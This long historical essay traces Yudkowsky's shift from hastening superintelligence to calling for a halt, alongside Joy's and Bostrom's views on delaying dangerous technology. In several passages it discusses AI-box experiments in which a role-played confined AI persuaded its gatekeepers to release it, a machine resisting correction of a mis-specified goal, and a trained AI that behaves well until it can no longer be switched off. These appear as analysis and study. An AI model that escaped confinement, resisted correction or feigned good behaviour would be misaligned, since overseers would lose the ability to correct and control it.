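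The same question came up in September 2000, when a subscriber, Eugene Leitl, said he would destroy a facility by force if it posed a convincing threat to the world. In *Eugene's nuclear threat* (Yudkowsky, 2000), Yudkowsky asked whether Leitl was so sure that he knew better than the people who had built the AI. He later warned that if Leitl stopped the wrong project, grey goo would wipe out everyone. Leitl told Yudkowsky that his rule also covered credible developers of grey goo, and that there were still several decades to look for solutions. If he was right about the timing, there was much less reason to hurry.

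Hal Finney, writing in the same thread as Yudkowsky, listed what would have to happen for a self-improving AI to kill everyone. Self-improvement would have to work without hitting a bottleneck, and the AI would have to try to destroy humanity and succeed. For nanotechnology to do the same, it would have to be possible, arrive early, lead to war and defeat every defence. Yudkowsky took most of the nanotechnology conditions for granted.

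In August 1999 Yudkowsky wondered whether he was being as naive about the abuse of AI as he thought Zyvex was about weapons, and whether any technology that could save the world could destroy it two years earlier. He hoped for a "sharp snap from prehuman to posthuman intelligence", too fast for anyone to use a half-finished AI as a weapon. But a sharp snap would also leave the builders no time to notice and correct a mistake.

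### Joy's call to relinquish

Three months after the Plan, Bill Joy drew the opposite conclusion from similar fears. Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*. As Markoff (2000) reported, he warned that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics could produce things that copy themselves, and that individuals or small groups could cause disasters with knowledge alone. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", or limiting the development of overly dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He cited as a precedent the American decision to give up biological weapons.

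Joy knew this would be hard. In an October 1999 talk, published as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (Joy, 2000), he explained that earlier weapons of mass destruction often needed large installations or rare expertise, while the new technologies would be small and portable. That is a reason both to control them and to expect control to fail. He told Salon, in *Killjoy* (2000), that the world was a very long way from any action. But he rejected "let's just go faster" as fatalism. He also doubted that better technology would provide a defence. As he explained to Walker in *An Interview with Bill Joy*, a defender against engineered viruses has to stop every one of them.

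In that interview, Joy also called nanotechnology "very much a computational science". He was not discussing the Plan, but the remark counts against it. If he was right, the cheaper software and more powerful computers that Yudkowsky wanted would also help the people he was trying to beat. An open-source architecture would also help every other AI team, including the least careful.

Max More replied to Joy in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that offered both wealth and military power, and that a partial ban would increase the danger by "disarming the responsible". He also thought relinquishment was unethical because it would leave billions of people to disease and ageing. More wanted open societies to develop all these technologies faster, with safeguards such as nanomachines designed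 to stop working without some rare ingredient. Yudkowsky agreed with More about bans, writing in February 2001 that the threats Joy described were "more or less real" but that Joy's remedies were unworkable. Unlike More, he did not expect safeguards or defences to make nanotechnology survivable, so he wanted the Singularity to arrive before nanotechnology.

The treaty against biological weapons, which Joy cites as a precedent, gives some support to each side. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme, as opponents of relinquishment would have predicted. Yet most countries did not develop such weapons, and no state has fought a major war with them since the treaty.

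### The assumptions in 2026

The assumption about nanotechnology failed most clearly. Yudkowsky had given a 95% chance that nanotechnology would arrive by 2020, but nobody had built an assembler by late 2026. Nanotechnology imposed no deadline in 2010, so a Singularitarian who spent those years making AI safer would have lost nothing to it. The two technologies may even arrive in the opposite order to the one he feared, since Forethought lists nanotechnology among the dangers that an intelligence explosion could bring. No government banned nanotechnology, so his claim that a ban would put it in worse hands remains untested.

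Yudkowsky's target dates for AI passed without a seed AI, but his estimate that ordinary progress would produce AI in 2020 was much closer. Programs that do part of the work of AI research arrived within a few years of that date. He was also right that helping programmers would be an early and profitable use of AI. He was wrong to insist that a mind would need extensive, brilliant hand-written design and could not come from a few simple principles and a lot of hardware. Big companies, not volunteers, build the leading systems of 2026, mostly by training very large networks on enormous amounts of data.

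Yudkowsky abandoned much of the programme almost at once. A note in the April 2001 version says that the founding of the Singularity Institute in July 2000 had made much of the document obsolete. The Institute did not plan to work in the open, an AI industry might be unnecessary, and a private team would design the seed AI in three stages. He kept the original strategy as a fallback in case seed AI proved harder than he expected.

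He has since also reversed his choice of AI over enhancement. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Yudkowsky now suggests raising human intelligence as a main way, or the main way, to avoid extermination by AI. That would require people to hold back AI first, and in 2000 he thought holding back a dangerous technology would only make matters worse.

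## The Singularity Institute: from hastening superintelligence to opposing it

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that he was reluctant to found a Singularity Institute himself, but he had already looked into how to start one. In *History of ExI and Foresight?* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he asked the Extropians' list who had founded groups like theirs, where the initial funding came from and what the charters contained. He said readers could guess why he wanted to know, but should not take it as a promise. Less than a year later, on 27 July 2000, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Atkins provided the initial funding.

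### An institute to build it

According to Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* (2001), the Singularity Institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement" the Singularity. Persuading other people was not the founders' main aim in setting it up. When the Institute received its tax exemption in April 2001, Yudkowsky told supporters that the world had moved "just a little closer to the horizon" (*SingInst receives tax-exempt status!*, Yudkowsky 2001).

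Sources differ on whether the Institute originally aimed to make AI "Friendly". According to Wikipedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the founders set out to accelerate AI development and turned to its risks only in 2005. But Timelines Wiki quotes the purpose on the Institute's tax forms from 2000 to 2006 as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Charities complete each year's form after the year ends, and Yudkowsky began to use the term "Friendly AI" only around 2001, so the forms are better evidence of the founders' aims by 2001 than of their aims in July 2000. Yudkowsky's later recollection in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* supports Wikipedia's account of the early period. He wrote that until 2000 his whole idea had been to get "a superintelligence, any superintelligence, as fast as possible".

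The Institute's public statements were calmer than the Plan. Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, copied the Institute's explanation that people would become able to create smarter-than-human intelligence within "the next few years or decades", through brain enhancement, direct links between brains and computers, or AI. The explanation repeated Vinge's forecast and, like him, took the name "Singularity" from the black hole. The benefits it described were those of the Apotheosis in plainer words. In one short summary, Yudkowsky wrote that a good superintelligence would bring "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity".

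The Institute built very little for some years. A programmer, Dmitriy Myshkin, led work on the Flare language from July 2001, but the Institute cancelled the project in 2003. In April 2003, Yudkowsky told an email list that the Institute still needed an executive director and bright programmers, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract them.

### Benevolence by design

The question of design came up because of Atkins, who was funding the project. In 2000, Yudkowsky noticed that people might prefer to live even if life had no meaning. In the post on his "tiny note of discord", he recalled why he didn't drop the matter. People who wanted to live regardless would have a motive to oppose his project and support one that respected their wish, and he found the idea of people fighting over the Singularity unbearably stupid. Atkins would probably be one of those people, and Yudkowsky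 did not want to take his money for something Atkins would regret. So he started to ask how a programmer would write a fallback morality into a machine, for use only if the machine found no real one.

Yudkowsky's almost book-length *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) defined Friendly AI as the production of actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in systems advanced enough to make real plans in the world. He meant it to cover far more advanced systems too, so he ruled out any safeguard that depends on the machine being stupid or believing something false. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could confine such a machine by force. In March and July 2002 he tested confinement in two conversations, playing an imprisoned AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. Both volunteers let him out. He kept the conversations private, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the volunteers,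 but the results undermined the confident claim that no one would ever let such an AI out.

Most of *Creating Friendly AI* is about how to give a machine a goal that its programmers cannot state correctly. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer road deaths, and each believes its side is safer. A machine that obeyed the party in power would copy any mistake that party made. A Friendly traffic controller would look for the aim behind the instruction, find out which side is safer and send the cars there. He wrote that, ideally, a Friendly AI would do the right thing even if every programmer was wrong.

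For this to work, the machine must treat what programmers tell it as evidence about its goal. Suppose a programmer means to write "protect everyone in the building" but writes "protect everyone on the list", and the list omits the cleaners. If the machine's goal is the sentence as written, it has a reason to resist correction, because the change would make it worse at achieving that goal. The correction is useful information if the goal is instead whatever the programmer was trying to say. Yudkowsky called this design "external reference semantics". It only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to make the machine care what the programmer was trying to say, and interpret that phrase as people do.

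He was too hopeful on this point. To the objection that an AI asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might turn the whole Solar System into computers and kill everyone, he answered that the story frightens people only because they all recognise the outcome as unfriendly. A machine that fully understood how people make such judgements might therefore need no compromises in its design. But a machine can understand what people would call unfriendly and still act that way. Bostrom and Fabulich had made much the same point to him in 1998.

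Still, in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky broke with the argument of that year by no longer treating the chance of a friendly superintelligence as fixed. He now thought that people could raise or lower it by how careful they were, and that "the future of humanity" was at stake. He did not yet conclude that anyone should wait. In the section on policy, he put minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment, Joy's word for giving up a technology, and a plus sign beside selective support for the right projects.

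### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Creating Friendly AI* left the machine's final goal open and allowed for an objective morality that the machine might discover. Yudkowsky offered a replacement around May 2004 in a paper first called *Collective Volition* and then *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He proposed that the first superintelligence work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wish they were. It would act only where those wishes agree.

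In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in box B, but he thinks it is in box A and asks for box A. A machine that obeys him gives him an empty box. A machine that follows his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, gives him box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was.

An invented example shows what "coherent" adds. A dirty well is causing fever in a village. Anna and Ben blame the nearby marsh and want to drain it, while Clara wants to keep it for the birds. Once all three know the real cause, they all want a clean well, and the machine can help with that. Anna and Clara still disagree about the marsh, which Anna finds ugly and Clara loves. If further knowledge or reflection would not bring them to agree, the machine has no shared wish to act on and leaves the marsh to the villagers. Yudkowsky wanted the machine to be slow to act on apparent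 agreement and quick to notice objections.

Unlike the objective morality of 1998, extrapolated volition depends on facts about human beings. An alien species that followed the same procedure would get a different result, and a machine would look for the answer only if its designers made it do so. Yudkowsky kept the best part of his old view, the belief that present opinions are probably wrong in ways nobody can yet see, so programmers should not make them permanent. He was no longer willing to see everyone die if the truth about morality required it. Under the new scheme, a machine could end humanity only if people would want that after learning and reflecting.

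Yudkowsky applied the rule to himself as well. In his 2008 post *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that he would like a superintelligence to set up a world with better rules and then fade into the background, but that he was "barred" from programming this preference into a Friendly AI.

The recipe still contains what look like moral choices. Somebody must decide whose wishes count, and whether animals' wishes do. The order in which people learn things may also affect what they come to want, in which case there is no single fact about what they would want "if they knew more". Even after all the learning, people might agree on very little. The recipe also specifies what to build but not how to build it. On his website Yudkowsky describes the paper modestly, as an attempt to describe what people might wish to do with a Friendly AI if they had the technical knowledge to build one.

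### What he retracted, and when

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of frank posts in September 2008. He wrote them from memory, saying he could not bear to reread his old texts, and admitted that he was unsure of the order of events and even the years.

He describes the turning point in *My Naturalistic Awakening*. In 2002 he was thinking about natural selection and human intelligence, which both produce clever designs. He was also writing a story about a device that is neither alive nor intelligent but allows only some futures to happen. He saw that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of outcomes, and he called anything that does so an "optimization process". On this view, intelligence steers towards whatever goal it has, and nothing about intelligence itself makes one goal better than another.

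He then considered the machine he had wanted to build in 1997. As far as its design made sense at all, he thought, it would have turned everything within reach into "generic tools", such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This fits the 1998 argument. A mind that has no final goal but expects to find one has a reason to collect whatever would be useful for any goal, and it would keep collecting forever if there were no goal to find.

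*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates this to late 2002. The introduction to the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, puts the final step in 2003, while a reader who remembered the period thought most of it had happened a year earlier than Yudkowsky said. What he wrote at the time supports the later dates. In January 2002, he still allowed in *Singularity Fun Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that there might be an objective morality, which he thought would probably make the whole essay irrelevant. That fits his memory of being unsure, even in 2002, whether the old plan could have worked.

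Elsewhere, the memoir makes Yudkowsky sound more innocent than the old texts show he was. He recalled that until 2000 he had treated every step towards superintelligence as a pure good "without a hint of danger". But in July 1999 he had put the chance of a benevolent superintelligence at only 50%, so he already saw the danger. His mistake was to think that no design choice could change those odds, and that a superintelligence that killed everyone might be right to do so.

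He also recalled that in 2001 he still thought of openness as good and secrecy as bad. Yet in the note he added to the Plan by April 2001, he wrote that the Institute did not plan to work in the open. He may have distinguished between publishing ideas and publishing code, but he does not say so in the memoir. He also recalled treating Friendly AI in 2001 as a contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". That may have been his private reason, but readers of *Creating Friendly AI* would not have known it, because the stakes he gives there are as large as they could be.

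Yudkowsky gives several reasons for having been wrong so long. One is his upbringing. In *Raised in Technophilia* he remembers his father saying that if the present system had existed a century ago, the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. Another is that he changed his mind gradually. As he moved from certainty to a 10% chance of error, then to 20%, he could repair the argument for the same plan at each step. He thought one large shock would have made him ask whether to keep the plan at all. He was also very good at refuting other people's arguments, and he wrote in his post on callow youth that he would have found the gap in his own if he had attacked it as hard.

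In 1998 Yudkowsky had set aside the possibility that nothing matters because it made no difference to his calculation. In 2008 he compared this to a blank spot on a map that might hide a land mine. Having a good excuse for not knowing what is there does not make the ground safer. He concluded that the best available guess about how to build a superintelligence may not be good enough to act on, even if somebody else is about to act on a worse one. He said he had not felt, before then, "that Nature was allowed to kill me".

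He also wrote that he knew in late 2002 that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". The record broadly supports him. The Institute dropped Flare in 2003 and never released the seed AI it had set out to write. In a message of 9 December 2002, which a reader quoted under the 2008 post, he said he would like organisations to work on enhancing human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if anyone would spend at least a hundred million dollars a year. But he was still thinking in terms of a race. He said he worked on AI instead because nobody was giving enough attention to enhancement and because "Moore's Law goes on ticking".

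### A race the Institute could not win

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to the new position in a comment on the post where Yudkowsky described it. He argued that a group that tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete design for an AI would probably miss something important. He also expected solving Friendliness to take longer than building a powerful AI. He therefore thought that if a small group insisted on solving Friendliness first, someone else would build a powerful AI before it did, and the group's work would be unlikely to affect the future.

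Yudkowsky replied that researchers could not add Friendliness later, because "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." He thought they had to forget their rivals before they could see what the problem required. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, added that there is no point in arriving first with something that will kill you. Both replies are good reasons for the Institute not to hurry, but they don't answer Legg, because the loser's caution makes little difference if the careless group wins.

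For the next decade or so the Institute tried to get around this. It moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, gained the investor Peter Thiel as a major donor, and ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research. Yudkowsky described his own long-term programme as a formal theory of how a mind could rewrite itself, including the part that does the rewriting, without losing its goals. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some reckless project at the last minute. The project that succeeded did not have to be "in MIRI's basement", he said, but its members would need to be far more worried than anyone then working on AI.

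By then the Institute had dropped the word it was named after. In January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, after agreeing to hand the Summits to Singularity University, a separate organisation. Yudkowsky explained on his website that "Singularity" had had a much narrower meaning when the Institute began and had since acquired "all sorts of unsavory connotations". He kept his own idea of the event but told readers to "forget the word", because his subject had little to do with faster chips. In Horgan's interview with him, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he more bluntly called it a suitcase word with too many incompatible meanings packed into it.

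In the same interview he said that outcomes were "not good by default". Yet he was still not asking for a ban. When Horgan asked what he would do as king of the world, he said he did not see how any law he could reasonably decree would delay AI for very long "on a planet where computers are already ubiquitous". He imagined a well-paid research project on an island, where people could study AI without publishing anything that would help others build it. In 2018 the Institute adopted a more limited form of this secrecy and began to keep its research private by default.

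### The call for a halt

The Institute's public position changed in the early 2020s, as large neural networks became much more capable and nobody knew how to specify their goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that researchers were far from solving this problem and that a failed first attempt would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. In 2023 he began to campaign publicly for a halt to advanced AI development, and in 2024 the Institute set up a team to work on how governments could achieve one.

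*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky published in September 2025 with Nate Soares, the Institute's president, argues to general readers that a superintelligence built with something like present methods and understanding would kill everyone. Engineers make a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour looks right, rather than by writing it line by line, and they cannot read its aims from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training may produce a machine that behaves well in training but wants something else, much as natural selection shaped people to leave descendants and people invented contraception. They think a superintelligence with almost any such aim would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and would be able to take them.

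They conclude that governments should stop the work everywhere by treaty, with inspectors monitoring the large collections of chips that training requires, and that states should be prepared to destroy an illegal data centre as a last resort. Under a similar draft agreement from the Institute's own researchers in November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs, tracks the chips and forbids some kinds of research. The Institute, which began with the aim of directly implementing the Singularity, now wants to make it illegal, at least until people know how to survive it.

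The change is less complete than it sounds.

| Premise | Yudkowsky around 1999–2000 | Yudkowsky and the Institute in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence would decide the future | Yes | Yes |
| It could pull ahead of people very quickly | Yes | Yes |
| People could confine or outwit it | No | No |
| Great intelligence brings good aims | Probably | No |
| A mind that improves itself drops arbitrary goals | Nearly certain | No, it tends to protect them |
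| Careful design could make the outcome better | No (until about 2001) | In principle, but not soon enough |
| Getting there sooner is better | Yes | No |
| Governments can usefully hold back a technology | No | They have to |

The premises about power stayed the same, but those about motive reversed. The row on arbitrary goals connects the two. In 1998 Yudkowsky expected such goals to fade as a mind rebuilt itself. He later argued the opposite, using the single example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he does not want people to die. A mind that can choose its future goals will judge the choice by its present ones. If so, the goals of the first self-improving machine may last forever, and the stability that Yudkowsky once counted on to make superintelligences good would prevent a bad one from improving its goals.

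He has partly returned to his 1999 view that nobody could improve the odds, as he now thinks nobody can improve them in time. In 1999 he concluded that the best course was to hurry, but he now concludes that it is to stop. His advice changed mostly because he sees the odds differently and no longer expects nanotechnology to destroy the world first.

The position in the last row is the hardest for Yudkowsky to defend against his younger self. Vinge and the Plan both held that banning a technology only passes it to someone worse, and in his 2008 posts Yudkowsky still thought the standard warnings about regulation were more or less right. The technology has since changed in one way that helps his case. In 2000 he imagined a seed AI running on a network of home computers, which no inspector could find, but the most powerful systems of the 2020s need warehouses full of special chips that very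 few companies can make. Treaties can regulate such facilities, as they do uranium enrichment plants. But if researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer chips, the warehouses will matter less each year. The Institute therefore also wants to forbid some research, which would be far harder to police.

### Whether the new conclusion is too confident

Hardly any serious critic now defends the belief Yudkowsky abandoned. The economist Bryan Caplan, who doubts that AI is a great danger, went through a list of Yudkowsky's premises in 2016 and immediately agreed that AIs are "not automatically nice". The dispute is about how likely a machine is to be so far from nice that everyone dies.

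Yudkowsky told Horgan that the Institute's worry could prove unfounded in three ways. There might be no intelligence explosion. Moral internalism might be true, so that any sufficiently advanced mind would be motivated to do what it recognized as right. Or the methods that engineers develop for controlling weak AIs might "carry over pretty well" to strong ones. The best reply to the book rests on the last of these. In a review, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that natural selection is a poor guide to what AI developers can achieve. Selection could not look ahead and had only one crude signal, the number of surviving offspring. Developers can put a system in situations chosen to tempt it, correct particular faults, examine its inner workings and start again. They can also use systems they already trust to check new ones. These methods don't have to give the machine perfect values,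 only values or habits of caution under which killing everyone is not worth trying.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that all these tests take place while people can still switch the machine off. The case that matters is the first one in which they cannot, and a clever machine has a reason to behave well until then. This answer is strong if the last step is large. But if each generation of machines is only slightly more capable than the last, the success of methods on ninety-nine generations is evidence, though not proof, that they will work on the hundredth. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast machines improve, a question Hanson and Yudkowsky had failed to settle in 1998. They took it up again at length in 2008, in exchanges that the Institute collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson expected many projects to improve together by borrowing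 from one another, with no small project overtaking the rest of the world. Events since then have supported him on that point, with several large companies close together at the front. This is less reassuring than it seems, because companies that train their systems in similar ways may all make the same mistake.

Other critics have objected to the form of the argument. Holden Karnofsky, who assessed the Institute for the charity evaluator GiveWell in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), thought that its scenario needed many separate things to be true and was less likely than it sounded. A chain of five steps, each 80% likely, holds only about a third of the time. Yudkowsky would say that the count goes the other way, and that a good outcome is the one that needs many things to go right. Both descriptions are possible because it is unclear which outcome should count as the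 default, and that choice does a lot of the work. (Karnofsky also thought that an AI built to pursue the Institute's own idea of Friendliness would be extraordinarily dangerous, so he was in one respect ahead of it.)

In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel argued that people who trust Yudkowsky because he saw the danger early should also count his other early forecasts, such as a nanotechnological catastrophe by about 2010. After a long discussion, Garfinkel wrote that he would either drop his overall claim about how much to defer or defend it better. Yudkowsky's record is a reason not to take the new probability on trust. He has twice been close to certain about superintelligence, and his two positions contradict each other. But he may have learned from being badly wrong once, and bad forecasts about nanotechnology do not show what is wrong with an argument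 about training.

Carlsmith's *Deep atheism and AI risk* traces the later view to a mistrust of Nature and of bare intelligence, a sense that neither is on our side. This is a good description of what replaced the earlier enthusiasm for technology. Mistrust may be wiser than trust when the stakes are this high, but neither is a basis for estimating a probability.

How much this confidence matters depends on the policy it is used to support. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would kill everyone has ample reason to want better tests and slower progress, even without believing the book's title. Threatening to bomb data centres is harder to justify because it could start a war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that enforcing a halt would halve the risk from AI but add two percentage points to the risk of an equally deadly war. If the risk from AI is 90%, the halt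 removes 45 points of risk and adds two. If it is 10%, the halt still removes five. At 3%, it removes only one and a half, which is less than it adds. So the Institute's case for an enforced halt can hold despite considerable doubt about its central claim, provided that the halt works and that war is as unlikely as in this example.

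## Bostrom's weighing of delay against risk

Two decades before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called for a halt, Nick Bostrom worked out a way to compare the harm of delaying superintelligence with the danger of rushing it. In 1998 he had urged Yudkowsky to take as many precautions as time allowed. His papers of 2002 and 2003 give a rough idea of how much delay precautions can justify, which depends heavily on whose lives count.

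### The transhumanists' FAQ

The World Transhumanist Association began in 1998 as an umbrella organisation to publicise transhumanist ideas and win them academic acceptance. Its main statement was *The Transhumanist FAQ*, which Bostrom wrote with contributions from nearly a hundred people. In July 1998 he added the singularity to the list of questions (Bostrom 1998, *FAQ*), and the following February he announced the completed text of more than 15,000 words (Bostrom 1999, *The FAQ is completed!*). Yudkowsky later helped to edit all of version 2.0.

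In version 2.1, Bostrom (2003) writes that "some thinkers conjecture" a singularity, a point at which the curve of technological progress becomes nearly vertical. This differs from Vinge's sense because Bostrom treats a self-improving mind above the human level as the most likely cause, not as part of the definition. He repeats his 1998 point that sudden change and unpredictability are separate claims. He reports that transhumanists disagree widely about how likely Vinge's scenario is, and he does not tell readers to bring it about.

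Elsewhere in the FAQ, he advises both speed and caution. In the answer on ethics, he writes that people "are not disposable" and cites the same 150,000 deaths a day as Yudkowsky. A week's delay in extending life therefore means a million more deaths, and he wants at least some fields to advance "with maximal speed". In the answers on danger, he warns that a badly designed superintelligence could cause human extinction, and he calls reducing such risks "a top priority". The two kinds of advice are compatible for a cancer drug, which endangers only the people who take it, but they conflict over superintelligence, which he thought might end ageing or kill everyone.

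### Existential risk and the order of inventions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". People usually make technology safe by trial and error, as they did with cars, but nobody can learn from such a disaster. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total risk below 25%. He ranked the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely cause of extinction and a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely.

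Bostrom's definition of existential disaster covers more than extinction. It would include a future in which humanity survived but never developed the means to become posthuman, and one in which a single uploaded person took control and allowed only a small part of what was possible. So a permanent end to technological progress is a disaster by definition, although a temporary delay need not be. This definition will persuade only people who already agree with transhumanists about what humanity's potential is. Someone who thinks ordinary human life is good enough might regret a permanent halt, but would hardly put it in the same class as everyone's death.

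Bostrom's rule of thumb, "Maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Under this rule, speed matters only if it changes that probability. Tim Freeman had proposed nearly the same rule to Yudkowsky in 1996.

Bostrom doubted that a ban on a profitable technology could stop everyone from developing it, and with self-copying nanomachines a single violation might be fatal. But he thought people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. He proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, and named this policy "differential technological development". In biology, for example, he wanted to speed up work on vaccines, drugs and sensors, and to delay biological weapons as long as possible.

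A hypothetical case shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose that small groups will be able to make a deadly virus in ten years, and that a vaccine against it will take fifteen. The world will be exposed for five years. If controls delay the virus by three years and extra funding brings the vaccine forward by three, the vaccine arrives a year before the virus. Slowing all of biology by three years would postpone the danger but leave the five years of exposure unchanged.

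Differential development requires people to know in advance which technologies protect and which endanger, and many do both. If work helps attack and defence equally, Bostrom considered it neutral, or useful when a responsible country does it. But each side in an arms race tends to consider itself responsible. He also wanted states to be ready, as a last resort, to use force against a country that refused to regulate dangerous nanotechnology, so differential development was not always milder than a ban.

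Superintelligence is the hardest case because it is both a danger and a possible protection. Bostrom put it among the technologies to speed up, arguing that it could help people quickly build defences against nanotechnology, whereas having nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. (He allowed an exception if uploading proved the better route to superintelligence, since nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.) Yudkowsky's Plan also places superintelligence before nanotechnology. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people created superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

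Great care takes time, and the phrase doesn't specify how much. Bostrom's argument also supports developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, but not at any particular pace. Delaying nanotechnology by five years does as much to put superintelligence first as speeding up superintelligence by five years, and it leaves more time for safety work.

Bostrom wanted builders to take care to give a superintelligence the right goal because, as in 1998, he expected it to keep whatever goal it started with. But they would not have to spell out that goal completely. A year before Yudkowsky published *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Bostrom suggested asking the machine to estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time with better memories and more intelligence.

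### What a utilitarian should want

Utilitarians think people should produce as much total well-being as possible, and on the usual version, a happy life that somebody could create counts as much as one that already exists. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) calculated how much potential well-being is lost by this standard while humanity remains on one planet.

Bostrom took the local supercluster of galaxies to contain about 10¹³ stars. He estimated that, with advanced technology, the resources around each star could run 10⁴² computer operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ minds at a time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 3 × 10²⁸ a second, which he rounds up to 10²⁹. A more cautious estimate, with no simulated minds and ten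 billion biological humans around each star, still gives more than ten trillion lives a second.

A utilitarian who could bring space colonisation forward by one second would therefore seem to do more good than any existing charity. But Bostrom argued that whether people ever colonise space matters far more than when they do. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people can realistically change the date by only years or decades. He wrote that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

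He does not show the working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Let P be the chance that humanity reaches the good future and T the number of years that future would last if it began now. Suppose a delay of d years raises the chance of success by Δ. The delay is worthwhile if (P + Δ)(T − d) is greater than PT, which means that

d < ΔT/(P + Δ).

If T is a billion years and Δ is one percentage point, the right-hand side is at least ten million years, because P + Δ cannot exceed one. An improvement of about one in a billion is enough to outweigh a one-year delay.

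The 10³⁸ lives cancel out of this calculation because they multiply both sides equally. A utilitarian ends up preferring safety to speed because the future could be very long, even if it is not very crowded. If humanity never left the Earth and lasted only another million years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would still be worth about ten thousand years of delay. The meaning of "astronomical waste" has shifted accordingly. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for what is lost through delay, but authors now typically use it for what humanity would lose by failing.

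The result depends more on the discount rate than on the number of stars. Bostrom says that valuing later goods somewhat less would not change his conclusion, but this is true only if the discount is tiny. At 1% a year, the distant future counts for so little that one percentage point of safety is worth about one year of delay.

The enormous numbers also matter when Bostrom compares existential risk with other causes. He tells utilitarians to make reducing it their "priority number one, two, three and four". A billion years at 10³⁸ lives a century comes to 10⁴⁵ lives. If an action has one chance in 10³⁰ of securing them, its expected benefit is 10¹⁵ lives, a million times as much as saving a billion people for certain. Philosophers use the term fanaticism for letting tiny chances of vast benefits outweigh large, certain ones, and many of them conclude that multiplying the benefit by its probability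 goes wrong in such cases. Nobody could tell such a chance from one a billion times smaller, or be sure that the action didn't slightly increase the risk.

One remedy is to ignore very small chances, but then a company could divide one serious danger into a million negligible ones and ignore them all. The objection is a good reason to distrust claims that one tiny contribution to safety outweighs everything else a person could do. It is much weaker against precautions that might lower a 25% risk by a percentage point.

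### Counting only people now alive

Many people do not think they owe anything to people who might never exist. On a person-affecting view, extinction is bad because of what it does to actual people, and the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Bostrom considered this view in *Astronomical Waste*. He reasoned that if nobody then alive would live to enjoy the future he described, extinction would deprive about six billion people of an average of forty years of life each, which would be terrible but roughly comparable to the toll of poverty and disease.

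Bostrom thought, however, that technology forecasts had too poor a record to justify putting the chance of a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing within present lifetimes below about 1%. If either happened, some people now alive might gain billions of years of experience, so anyone who cared only about people now alive had to weigh their risk of dying in a catastrophe against their risk of dying of old age first. In *Existential Risks* he had noted that if a desirable future must include the people now living, even a smooth transition eighty years away would be an existential disaster, because nearly all of them would be dead by then.

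At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die during a year's delay, or 0.7% of a population of 8.2 billion. Delay is worth it if it cuts the chance of everyone's death by more than about 0.7 percentage points. The threshold is lower when the remaining risk is high, because launching earlier would probably not have saved the people who died during the delay. If the risk is still 50% after a year's work, a cut of about 0.35 points is enough.

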